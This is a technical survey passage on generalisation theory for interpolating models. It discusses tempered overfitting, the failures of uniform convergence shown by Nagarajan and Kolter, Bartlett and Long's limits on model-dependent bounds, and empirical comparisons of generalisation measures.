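Many interpolating methods fall between nearly optimal and useless on noisy data. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides learning methods into three types by the limit of their true risk as n grows. The table assumes K equally common classes.

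| Type | Limit for classification | Limit for regression | Interpolating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Bayes risk | Bayes risk | Neighbours weighted by a singular kernel |
| Tempered | Between the Bayes risk and 1 − 1/K | Above the Bayes risk but finite | Nearest neighbour, simplicial interpolation, Laplace kernel |
| Catastrophic | 1 − 1/K, the risk of guessing | Infinite | Gaussian kernel, regression at the double descent peak |

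Two tempered methods can perform very differently. When 10% of labels are wrong and inputs have 20 coordinates, the nearest-neighbour rule disagrees with the best classifier on 10% of new examples, while simplicial interpolation disagrees on 0.09%.

The data distribution stays fixed in these limits, whereas most proofs of benign overfitting let the number of dimensions grow with the number of examples. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all such results for neural networks require many more dimensions than examples. But common image datasets such as CIFAR-10 have far more images than pixel values per image.

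For kernel regression, Mallinar and colleagues derive the type of overfitting from the kernel's eigenvalues, which play the same role as the variances in linear regression. If the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^−α with α above 1, the square loss approaches ασ², where σ² is the Bayes risk. For the Laplace kernel on inputs with d coordinates, α is (d + 1)/d, so the loss exceeds the Bayes risk by about σ²/d. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, and its loss grows without limit. Adding a fixed ridge penalty makes the overfitting benign for both kernels, but the fitted models no longer interpolate.

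The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, so the constants may be off. In one dimension, for example, the Laplace kernel's fit is close to straight lines between neighbouring points. A direct calculation for straight lines gives a limit of (5/3)σ², while the formula gives 2σ². However, simulations with specially built kernels matched the formula.

The result for the Gaussian kernel concerns square loss and unlimited data, so it may not conflict with the earlier MNIST experiments, in which a Gaussian kernel machine still predicted well after interpolating 15,000 noisy digits. In Mallinar and colleagues' simulations, when the inputs had more dimensions, the loss started to diverge only at larger sample sizes, so 15,000 digits may be too few to show the divergence.

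*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compared five interpolating methods on the same artificial problem. One input feature with eight possible values determined the label, apart from random flips, and the other 16 input bits were irrelevant. The Bayes risk was 0.15, and each method trained on 4,096 examples.

| Method | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stored labels for training inputs, majority vote for others | 0.001 | 0.001 |
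| Random forest | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.001 | 0.131 |

The majority vote in the first row is among training examples with the same value of the relevant feature, so a single wrong label barely affects it. Nikolaou proves that all interpolating models store the same amount of information about the label noise. They differ in how much the noise affects new predictions. In principle, one can measure this effect by retraining a method on many fresh training sets and recording how much its prediction for a given new input varies. With two classes, if the most common prediction for that input is the best one, the excess risk at that input is the probability of a different prediction times |2η(x) − 1|.

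To estimate how much a model's predictions vary with the training sample, one can train it on each half of the data and count how often the two resulting models disagree on unlabelled inputs. On 15 real datasets with noisy labels, choosing the overparameterised model with the least variation worked about as well as fivefold cross-validation and took a quarter of the computation. The method can rank models that have the same training risk, but it can fail if a model underfits or if the noise affects some classes more than others.

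### Where trained networks fall

Mallinar and colleagues trained large image networks until they interpolated noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and of a dataset of house-number images. As the training sets grew, the error on clean test labels levelled off above zero, at a higher level when there was more noise. They saw the same when they trained a small network on a much simpler problem, in which the correct label was always 1. They call interpolating networks tempered, but add that their datasets were moderate in size and that networks might overfit benignly on other tasks.

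In those classification experiments, the error on clean labels seemed to approach the share of flipped training labels, as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule. At q = 0.8, such a network would get 40% of the clean labels wrong and have a true risk of 0.48 on noisy ones. A correct and useful capacity term would have to lie between 0.48 and 0.5, but there would be hardly any successful prediction to explain. The noise argument is therefore strongest for models that come close to the Bayes risk, such as the kernel machines on MNIST.

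More recent results vary with the task and the amount of noise. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on synthetic reasoning problems with some wrong answers in the training set. The models first learned the general rule and only later memorised the wrong answers. By the end, they reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and were also almost perfect on clean validation problems, so the overfitting looks benign. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) used arithmetic problems with about 80% noise. The models still represented the correct rule internally, but fitting the noisy labels suppressed it.

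*Deep lifts* (2026) proves an upper bound on the risk of interpolating networks. When a constant share of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off above zero as the amount of data grows. The paper describes this as unsurprising because experiments usually find tempered overfitting. But since the result is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the risk itself levels off above zero.

### Whether it is better to stop before interpolating

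Even if fitting the noise does little harm, not fitting it may be better. Belkin stresses that good predictions don't require interpolation and that in some models regularisation is provably better.

Mallinar and colleagues found that, on the house numbers, networks stopped at the best point in training approached zero error on clean labels as the training set grew, even with a lot of label noise, while interpolating networks did not. In a small regression problem, the test loss fell nearly to the Bayes risk early in training. It began to rise once the training loss dropped below the Bayes risk, when the network could improve its fit only by fitting noise.

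There is also a proof for a simpler model, a linear classifier trained on the cross-entropy loss, in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). With early stopping, the classifier's excess loss approaches zero, but if training continues indefinitely, its weights keep growing and the excess loss becomes infinite. The number of examples needed to bring the error rate close to the Bayes risk grows polynomially with early stopping, but exponentially for any interpolating classifier.

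Large image networks may be an exception. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) proposes, as an empirical hypothesis, that large, deep networks with competitive test accuracy don't benefit from early stopping, even with extensive label noise. Existing theory for shallow networks predicts the opposite, as the paper notes. The hypothesis also conflicts with the house-number results, although differences in architecture or training might explain this. Even if the hypothesis is correct, these networks don't necessarily overfit benignly, because a network's test error can be lowest at the end of training and still be well above the Bayes risk.

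## Why uniform convergence can fail even for the models training produces

The random-label experiments don't rule out bounds that cover only the networks that training produces from real data. Theorists published many such bounds in the following years. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several of these bounds get larger as the training set grows. They also proved that in some examples two-sided uniform convergence can't give a useful bound, even if it covers only the models that training produces.

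Their examples have no label noise, and the trained models have almost no gap between training risk and true risk, but uniform convergence can't be used to prove that the gap is small. This differs from Belkin's noise argument, where the gap itself is large.

### Five criteria for an explanation

Nagarajan and Kolter list five properties that a bound on the gap should have if it is to explain why deep networks predict well:

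1. It is small, ideally below 1.
2. It varies with the network's width and depth as the gap does, for instance by shrinking when the network gets wider.
3. It applies to the network that stochastic gradient descent produces, without later changes to the network or explicit regularisation. (Stochastic gradient descent is the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples.)
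4. It grows when more of the training labels are random.
5. It shrinks at the same rate as the gap when the training set grows.

They knew of no bound that met all five. Most bounds for the original network were very large. Smaller bounds usually applied only to a compressed or randomised version of the network, or required a carefully chosen learning rate or batch size.

Researchers had largely overlooked the fifth property. Classical bounds that count parameters come close to having it, since they shrink as 1/√n, but they are far too large to be useful. Bounds based on weight norms may lack it, because the norms can depend on n.

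### Bounds that grow with the training set

To measure this, Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on different numbers of MNIST images. They trained on one image at a time and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, where the margin is the score for the correct label minus the highest other score. They chose this stopping rule so that networks trained on different amounts of data would be comparable.

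They evaluated two well-known bounds of the spectral-norm type. Up to constants and logarithms, one of them is

(B·d·√h / (γ·√n)) · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_d‖ · dist

where B is the largest input length, d the depth, h the width and γ the margin. ‖W_k‖ is the spectral norm of layer k, and dist measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values, relative to these norms. The other bound differs mainly in how it measures that distance.

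The test error fell as n^−0.43, while both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Most of this growth came from the product of the spectral norms, which rose roughly in proportion to n. With 16 times as much data, the √n in the denominator quadruples, but the product becomes about 16 times as large.

The last two columns below give the effect of 16 times as much data, calculated from the measured rates.

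| Setting | Test error | Norm bounds | Test error multiplied by | Bounds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batches of 1 | n^−0.43 | n^0.68 | 0.30 | 6.6 |
| Five layers, batches of 32 | n^−0.44 | n^−0.23 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^−0.35 | n^−0.066 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

The norms of Belkin and colleagues' kernel machines also grew with the training set, but label noise caused that growth. MNIST has hardly any wrong labels, so noise is unlikely to be the cause here.

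Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to improve the bounds, including measuring distances from the centre of the region where trained networks end up instead of from the starting weights. But when they trained two networks from the same starting weights on separate samples of digits, the distance between the trained networks also grew with n. Even training on the same digits in a different order moved the final weights a long way. Yet every network on the straight line between the two trained networks had the same test error as they did.

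Another idea was to use a larger margin γ, which makes the capacity term smaller. If γ is the median margin, half of the training digits count as errors, so the bound on the true risk is at least 0.5 before the capacity term is added. Even with this margin, the capacity term grew as n^0.48.

They also checked whether the cross-entropy loss was causing the distance from the starting weights to grow, since it lets weights grow indefinitely. With the square loss, this distance still grew as n^0.35, while the test loss fell as n^−0.38.

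The difference between the average training and test margins fell as n^−0.33, so it could explain only a small part of why bounds based on margins are loose. The networks might have raised their scores sharply around each training digit without moving the boundary between classes. Margins would then be much larger on training digits than on new ones, which alone would make these bounds loose.

For 16,384 digits, switching from large to small batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, although the test error fell slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add random movement to the weights, which increases the norms but hardly affects predictions on new data.

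### The tightest two-sided bound

These measurements concern particular bounds, and a bound based on a better norm might behave differently. To cover all norms at once, Nagarajan and Kolter define the smallest bound that two-sided uniform convergence could give for a training algorithm and a distribution.

Choose a collection 𝒮 of training sets that has a total probability of at least 1 − δ. Let H be the set of models that the algorithm produces from the training sets in 𝒮. Then find the largest value of

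|R(f) − R̂_S(f)|

over all models f in H and all training sets S in 𝒮, where R̂_S(f) is the average loss of f on S. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest value that any choice of 𝒮 gives.

Nobody could compute this bound in practice, because it requires knowing the distribution. But two-sided bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or weight norms must all cover at least the models in H, so they can't be smaller than this bound and are vacuous whenever it is.

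The definition compares each model with every training set in 𝒮, not only the one that produced it. This makes the convergence uniform, but it is also why uniform convergence can fail. A model can fit its own training set and predict well, yet do badly on some other training set in 𝒮.

Nagarajan and Kolter give a contrived example. Suppose the inputs have a symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian centred on zero, and a learner classifies every input correctly except the mirror images −x of its training inputs x. A new input is almost never one of these mirror images, so the true risk is 0. But the mirror images would also make an ordinary training set, and the learner trained on the original set misclassifies all of them, so a uniform convergence bound that covers both sets must be 1.

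### A linear classifier that memorises noise

Gradient descent can produce the same failure in a simple linear classifier. Each input in Nagarajan and Kolter's example has a few signal coordinates that determine the label and D noise coordinates that are irrelevant to it. The labels 1 and −1 are equally common. For an input with label y, the signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so the noise part z has a squared length of about 32.

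The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. All weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step per example, which adds the input times its label to the weights. After n examples, the signal weights are 2nu and the noise weights are

y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ

For any input, the signal contributes (2nu)·(2u) = 4n‖u‖² = 4 to the score for the correct label.

The noise weights contain a copy of each training example's noise. When the model is evaluated on a training example, the copy of that example's noise moves the output toward the correct label by ‖z‖², or about 32. The copies from the other n − 1 examples add small terms with random signs, and the sum of these terms has a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). For a new example, the noise weights contribute only random terms of this kind.

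With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, the standard deviation is about 1. The scores for the correct label are then:

| Example | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | +4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| New example | +4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise flipped | +4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier gets a new example wrong only if the noise lowers the score by about four standard deviations, which happens about once in 25,000 examples. Its training risk is 0, so the gap between its training risk and true risk is also about 1 in 25,000.

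The last row shows the result of reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set while keeping the signals and labels. The memorised noise now counts against the correct label and outweighs the signal, so the classifier gets all 1,000 flipped examples wrong. Gaussian noise is as likely as its negative, so the flipped training set is exactly as probable as the original. It gives a misleading estimate of true risk only for this classifier.

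### Why we can't leave out the flipped sets

The definition lets us leave out training sets with a total probability of δ. But every training set S has a flipped set S′ on which the classifier trained on S fails. To break up all the pairs, we would have to leave out one set from each, which would remove half of the total probability, while δ = 0.05 lets us remove only a twentieth.

The proof makes this precise with a union bound. Suppose we have chosen some collection 𝒮, and we draw a training set S at random. Four things could go wrong with the argument:

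- S is outside 𝒮, with probability at most δ.
- S′ is outside 𝒮, also with probability at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
- The classifier trained on S has a high true risk, with probability at most δ.
- That classifier gets some of S′ right, with probability at most 2δ/3.

The total probability is less than 4δ, so for any δ up to 1/4 there is some S for which none of these events occurs. For δ = 0.05, at least 81% of training sets have this property. The classifier trained on such an S has a true risk of at most a small ε but misclassifies every point in S′, so the largest difference between empirical and true risk is at least 1 − ε.

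Nagarajan and Kolter prove the result for any ε > 0 and any δ up to 1/4, provided D is at least on the order of both n·ln(n/δ) and n·ln(1/ε). With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's gap is at most ε, but the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

A bound that takes a different value for each classifier has the same problem, because most of the trained classifiers have their own flipped set in 𝒮. Margins don't help either, since Nagarajan and Kolter show that no choice of margin gives a guarantee below 1/2, the risk of random guessing.

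The usual norm bound for linear classifiers illustrates the theorem. It is proportional to the length of the weights times the length of the inputs, divided by the margin times √n, where n is the number of training examples. In this example the weights have length about 6√n, so √n cancels. The inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, which gives 6 × 5.7/36, or about 0.94, whatever n is. The standard theorem multiplies this by 2.

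If we set the noise weights to zero, the classifier still predicts well, and a bound based on its few remaining parameters is small. The theorem implies that no two-sided uniform convergence argument can extend this bound to the original classifier. Some later explanations instead bound the risk of a simpler surrogate like this one and compare the trained model with it.

The example is unrealistic in that, if D stays at a million, more training data makes the classifier worse, because it memorises more noise. With 16,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 4 and the true risk is about 16%. Nagarajan and Kolter call this effect a minor artefact. If the classifier also had to estimate the signal direction from the data, the error from that estimate would fall as n grows, and for large enough D it would be the larger part of the total error.

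They prove the same result for an infinitely wide network with exponential units in which only the output weights are trained. For this network, the number of noise coordinates needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

### Two spheres

The linear example needs many more noise coordinates than training examples. For a more realistic case, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The points were spread evenly over the spheres, so no coordinate was pure noise. The training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and training again stopped when 99% of the points had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

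They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new set is again exactly as probable as the original training set. The network misclassified every point in it, even when the set had about 60,000 points, although nobody had trained it to.

Plots of the network's decisions show why. Near a training point, the boundary between the classes bulges outwards or inwards, so the closest point on the other sphere gets the same label. Near a random new point, the boundary usually runs between the two spheres, as it should. Each moved point is only 0.1 away from its training point. But in 1,000 dimensions, a new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.3 away from the closest of tens of thousands of training points on that sphere, so new points almost never fall inside a bulge.

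This is an experiment, not a proof, and the result depends on the setup. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the new points and the moved points correctly, so the argument fails in that case. The network also has to be sufficiently overparameterised, and with too many training points it misclassifies fewer of the moved points.

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest informally that the problem may remain with an outer radius of 2. The boundary could still have small irregularities that don't reach either sphere. In practice, people deriving a bound don't know the exact distribution, so the bound must also hold for other distributions, including one whose spheres pass through these irregularities.

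Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that, in real networks, stochastic gradient descent finds a fit that is simple at a large scale but irregular at a small scale. The simple part determines nearly all predictions on new data. The irregular part comes from accidental features of the training set and affects predictions only in improbable regions, but it makes uniform convergence bounds large. This resembles the smooth function with spikes from the discussion of benign overfitting, but here the irregularities appear even when all the labels are correct. They also suggest that bounds for compressed or randomised networks may be small because compression and randomisation suppress the irregular part.

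The MNIST measurements fit this conjecture, since the weights depended strongly on the sample and the order of the digits while the test error didn't. But nobody constructed a misleading MNIST training set in these experiments, and doing so would be harder because the distribution of handwritten digits has no known symmetry to exploit.

### The failure is on the harmless side

The theorem depends on the bound being two-sided. On the flipped set, the classifier has a training risk of 1 and a true risk of nearly 0, so the training risk is far too pessimistic. A useful guarantee only has to rule out a true risk much higher than the training risk.

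*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) extends the argument to minimum-norm linear regression, where the usual two-sided bounds also can't show that the true risk approaches the Bayes risk, whatever set of models they cover. But the model that causes the failure has a low true risk and a high training risk, which the paper calls "not a particularly concerning failure mode".

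The paper also points out that the same approach can't prove limits on one-sided bounds. In the linear example, almost all trained classifiers have a true risk of at most ε. Training risk is never negative, so the true risk of such a classifier exceeds its training risk by at most ε on every possible training set. The tightest one-sided bound is therefore at most ε. This bound is valid but doesn't explain the gap, because we have to know that the classifiers predict well before we can choose the set of models. To prove limits on one-sided bounds, theorists have to restrict what the bound may depend on, as Bartlett and Long later did.

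Nagarajan and Kolter state that their theorem doesn't cover one-sided bounds. They reply that existing techniques bound the difference between training risk and true risk in both directions, and that none of them is easy to make purely one-sided. The objection is logically correct, but the theorem still applies to the VC, Rademacher and covering-number bounds that theorists had used.

PAC-Bayes bounds seem to be an exception, because theorists usually state them in one direction. They limit the average risk of a randomly perturbed network, with a complexity term for how far it departs from a preference fixed before seeing the data. If a is the average training risk and b the average true risk of the perturbed networks, the underlying theorem limits

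a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This quantity is small only if a and b are close. For a = 0.5 and b = 0.01, it is about 1.6, even though these networks do better on new data than on the training set.

To get a bound for a single unperturbed network, theorists either add terms for how much the perturbation changes its risk or require a margin large enough that the perturbation doesn't change its predictions. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that both methods reduce to two-sided convergence. They show that in the linear example, the first method's bound is at least about e^(−3/2), or 0.22, even if the true risk is close to zero.

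Nagarajan and Kolter describe such guarantees as nearly vacuous, but 0.22 is well below the risk of guessing. Actual PAC-Bayes bounds for this classifier may be much larger, since 0.22 is only a lower limit, but this proof doesn't show that they are vacuous. The proof also doesn't apply to bounds that keep the random perturbation. They suspect that any other way of removing the perturbation would have the same problem, but they don't prove it.

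### Batches and regularisation

Whether the bounds on MNIST grow with the training set size n depends on the batch size. With batches of 32, the bounds shrink, but still too slowly. When networks wider and narrower than the one in the main experiment were trained on one example at a time, their bounds grew even faster than in that experiment, as n^0.79 for a width of 2,000 and n^0.94 for a width of 128.

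Nagarajan and Kolter also say that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. They leave this case aside because the puzzle is why networks predict well without explicit regularisation. But practitioners often use weight decay, so these results leave out many real networks.

Weight decay wouldn't help in the linear example. If training maximises the sum of the scores for the correct labels minus a penalty on the squared length of the weights, the best weights differ from the earlier ones only by a constant factor, so every prediction stays the same. A method that shrank the noise weights more than the signal weights could help.

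### Later versions of the theorem

Later summaries often overstate the theorem. For example, Leroux and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that Nagarajan and Kolter proved any uniform bound over a fixed set of models "must be vacuous in deep learning", because such sets contain models that memorise random noise.

The theorem concerns particular examples, not deep learning in general. Zhang and colleagues object to bounds over all networks because those networks include models that fit random labels. Nagarajan and Kolter make a different argument, which holds even when every model in the set has low true risk. Their theorem also doesn't cover the survey's one-sided definition of the gap, which is the largest excess of true risk over training risk.

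Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, limits the claim to "some example overparameterized settings", although its abstract does not mention that the bounds must be two-sided. The thesis suggests that future work might modify uniform convergence rather than abandon it. Ebtekar and colleagues count the theorem among several meaningful negative results, but they also cite positive ones and say it is unclear whether explanations of this kind apply to practical networks.

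### Norm bounds from 2025 and 2026

Theorists have continued to improve norm bounds, and some are now much smaller. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer. For a network with a single output, their main measure is

|v₁|·‖w₁ − w₁⁰‖ + … + |v_h|·‖w_h − w_h⁰‖

where w_j contains the weights into hidden unit j, w_j⁰ contains their starting values and v_j is the weight out of the unit. A hidden unit adds little if its incoming weights have barely moved or if its outgoing weight is small. Older bounds multiply the total movement of all incoming weights by the total size of all outgoing weights, which can be much larger.

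Lei and Xie trained networks to tell 1s from 7s on 13,007 MNIST images and airplanes from automobiles on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The widest network had 262,144 hidden units and about 270 million weights. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 at every width, while each of the earlier bounds they tested exceeded 1 in at least some settings. They call this non-vacuous, but with two classes a bound must be below about 0.5 to guarantee that a network does better than guessing.

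The new bound does well on the second of Nagarajan and Kolter's criteria because it hardly changes with width. Lei and Xie didn't test the fifth, since they varied the width but not the number of training images. They used batches of 256 and stopped once the training error fell below 10% or after a fixed number of epochs. Nagarajan and Kolter's networks had to fit 99% of the examples by a wide margin, and their bounds behaved worst with very small batches.

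With inputs of length 1, as in these experiments, the main term of Lei and Xie's bound is their measure divided by √n. This term shrinks at the right rate only if the measure stays roughly constant as the training set grows. In Nagarajan and Kolter's deep networks, the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. If the new measure grew that fast, it would cancel most of the √n. It might grow more slowly, but this has to be tested by experiment. The bound also relies on Rademacher complexity, which limits the difference between training risk and true risk in both directions, so the bound can't be small for the network in the two-sphere experiment.

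*Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025) does vary the number of training images. It compares its bound with the test error on MNIST and finds good agreement for networks whose weights the researchers constructed to give zero training loss, but worse agreement for networks trained in the ordinary way from random starting weights. The test set contained only 20 samples, too few for a precise comparison. Neither work shows that a norm bound for ordinarily trained networks shrinks as fast as their test error.

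## What a bound can infer from the trained model or the training algorithm

A norm bound computes an upper limit on the true risk from the learned weights, the number of training examples and the failure probability δ. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) shows that for minimum-norm linear regression, any bound that uses only these inputs must sometimes be very loose. The theorem covers one-sided bounds, unlike that of Nagarajan and Kolter, whose noise-flipped training set makes a good model look bad. Bartlett and Long construct the more worrying case, in which such a bound cannot distinguish a model with high true risk from one with low true risk.

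### Bounds that use only the learned model

Their setting is linear regression with noisy labels and square loss. A bound is a function ε(h, n, δ) of the learned model h, the number of examples n and δ. It is valid if the excess risk of h is at most ε(h, n, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution whose inputs and labels are, roughly, no more spread out than a standard Gaussian. They add one mild condition. For some constant c,

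ε(h, n₂, δ) ≤ c · ε(h, n₁, δ) whenever n₂/2 ≤ n₁ ≤ n₂

The condition is that, for the same model, using up to twice as much data raises the bound by at most a factor of c. A bound that never rises with n when the model is fixed meets this condition with c = 1. This includes the norm bounds that grew with the MNIST training set, since their growth came only from changes in the learned weights.

By the theorem, for every such bound there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but the bound exceeds a positive constant with probability at least 1/2. This holds for most values of n, with fewer exceptions as δ shrinks.

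Bartlett and Long's proof compares two learning problems. In the first, inputs come from a Gaussian with about n² dimensions, one with a large variance and the rest with tiny ones, so that overfitting is benign. In the second, inputs recur because they all come from a fixed set of 2n points drawn from that Gaussian. Each time a point comes up, its label gets fresh noise with variance σ². The training set has about 1.39n examples, so half of the points never appear in it, about 35% appear once and 15% appear more than once.

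On a point that appeared once in the training data, the model predicts that point's noisy training label. A fresh label for the same point has its own noise, so the expected square loss is 2σ², twice the minimum. These points alone raise the true risk by about 0.35σ².

In the problem with new inputs, every input comes from the continuous Gaussian, so none repeats. If an input has several labels, minimum-norm regression fits their average, so the learned model depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each. Bartlett and Long choose the labels in the problem with new inputs to match those averages, so the learned models have the same distribution in both problems.

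| | Recurring inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 1.39n | about n |
| Distinct training inputs | about n | about n |
| Chance that a test input was in the training set | about 1/2 | 0 |
| Excess risk | at least 0.35σ² | at most of order 1/√n |

A valid bound must usually be at least 0.35σ² for the models from the problem with recurring inputs. The problem with new inputs produces the same models, so the bound can differ between the two problems only through the number of examples. The condition then implies that the bound is at least 0.35σ²/c for the problem with new inputs too.

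The training risk would help distinguish the problems. It is 0 with new inputs and about 0.28σ² with recurring ones, because no model can fit two different labels at the same point. But a WYSIWYG bound would still not be tight if its capacity term depended only on the model and n. With recurring inputs, the true risk is at least 1.42σ², so the term must be at least 1.14σ². If the term never rises with n, it is at least as large with new inputs, where the actual gap is only about 0.83σ².

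A bound that used the training inputs could depend on whether any of them repeat, and a bound that assumed continuous inputs would not have to hold for recurring inputs. The benign overfitting theorem gives a low risk for the problem with new inputs because it uses the true variances of the inputs in every direction. Bartlett and Long note that the training set gives a very poor estimate of these variances when overfitting is benign.

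### Bounds that also use the training set

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) allows the capacity term to depend on the whole training set S as well as the learned model h. It calls a bound uniformly tight if, for every algorithm and distribution, the bound is close to the true risk with high probability.

To study such bounds, they call a class of models estimable with accuracy ε if some formula E(h, S) comes within ε of the true risk, with high probability, for every algorithm and every distribution on which some model in the class makes no errors. They define an overparameterised setting, without counting parameters, as a collection of distributions for which no algorithm reliably reaches a true risk below some level α when the distribution is picked at random from the collection.

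Their theorem says that a class with a large VC dimension d is not estimable with accuracy better than about 1/8 from d/2 or fewer examples. For example, suppose that there are only 100,000 photographs, that any labelling of them is possible, and that the training set consists of 50,000 random draws. About 61% of the photographs never appear in it. Now consider two ways in which a learner could arrive at a classifier h that fits the training set:

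- The true labels are random, and the learner guesses at random on the photographs it hasn't seen. Its true risk is about 0.30.
- The true labels are random, and the learner always outputs h, which happens to be the true labelling. Its true risk is 0.

In both cases, h is a random labelling and S is a random sample labelled by h, so E(h, S) has the same distribution in each. A value close to 0.30 is wrong in one case, and a value close to 0 is wrong in the other. A value of 0.15 is off by 0.15 in both.

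Gastpar and colleagues stress that every estimator fails on about 49% of combinations of algorithm and distribution. But that percentage gives every labelling equal weight, and nearly all labellings are random noise, so it doesn't show how often a bound fails on real photographs. Gastpar and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't show that any particular bound is loose for a particular algorithm and distribution.

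### Bounds that know the algorithm

If we know that a learner always outputs h, then h's training risk is a good estimate of its true risk by Hoeffding's inequality. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also consider formulas that use a complete description of the algorithm. For these formulas, they find a trade-off between learning well and having a tight bound.

Suppose inputs are pairs of whole numbers (x₁, x₂) from 0 to 10, and the label is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ modulo 11, with a₁ and a₂ unknown. A learner that prefers functions that ignore x₂ sees one example, f(3, 5) = 6, and outputs 2x₁, which fits. If the true function also ignores x₂, the learner has found it and its true risk is 0. But 10x₂ also fits, since 50 is 6 modulo 11. Any two different functions of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so if the true function is 10x₂, the learner's true risk is about 0.91. Knowing how the learner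 works doesn't tell us which function is the true one.

The same problem arises when there are more coordinates than examples. With 11 possible labels, no formula comes within 0.45 of the true risk with probability at least 0.6 on every distribution. Guessing 0 or 0.91 by coin flip already succeeds half the time. More generally, if a learner reaches a true risk of ε on the distributions it is biased toward, no formula can reliably estimate its risk to within (α − ε)/2, a margin that grows as ε falls.

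Gastpar and colleagues conclude that an algorithm "cannot perform well and be certain of it when it does". This conclusion holds only if training sets from the preferred distributions look much like those from the others. With a second example, a wrong function that ignores x₂ would fit by accident only about one time in 11, so a good fit would be evidence of success. People who train image classifiers can also set aside 10,000 test images without losing much accuracy, but the learner here needs every example it has.

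Some later summaries exaggerate these results. *PAC-Chernoff Bounds* (2023), for instance, describes algorithm-dependent bounds as "provably vacuous". The theorem shows only that they can't be tight for every distribution, and a loose bound can still be better than guessing.

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies how accurately true risk can be estimated on average over a fixed collection of distributions. It considers a set of functions, any two of which agree on about half of all inputs, and a learner that outputs one of these functions whenever one fits the training examples. With ten examples and 1,024 functions, each wrong function fits with probability about 1/1,024, so on average about one wrong function fits as well as the right one. The paper proves that with m examples and about 2^m functions, every estimate of true risk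 is wrong by about 1/4 or more with probability at least 0.16.

They also show that every class with a large VC dimension d contains a set of functions that causes this problem when there are at most √d/10 examples. Even for d = 100 million, that is only 1,000 examples. They leave open what happens when the number of examples is between √d and d.

### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

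A bound can be far too large and still show which of two networks has the smaller gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* for about 40 measures, some from proven bounds and others from experiments. They trained more than 10,000 image networks in total. Their main analysis uses 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped training each network at a cross-entropy of about 0.01, because differences in training loss would otherwise have helped to predict the gap.

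They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. A measure can score well just by tracking one setting, such as depth, so the second score below compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
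|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route through the network. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%. Sharpness ranked about 74% of pairs of networks correctly by their gaps. The spectral-norm bound ranked about 77% of pairs incorrectly, partly because deeper networks had smaller gaps but larger bounds.

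Gastpar and colleagues suggest that their 2023 theorem partly explains why the measures in this study aren't tight. But the theorem doesn't address whether a measure ranks networks correctly, so it doesn't explain the negative correlations.

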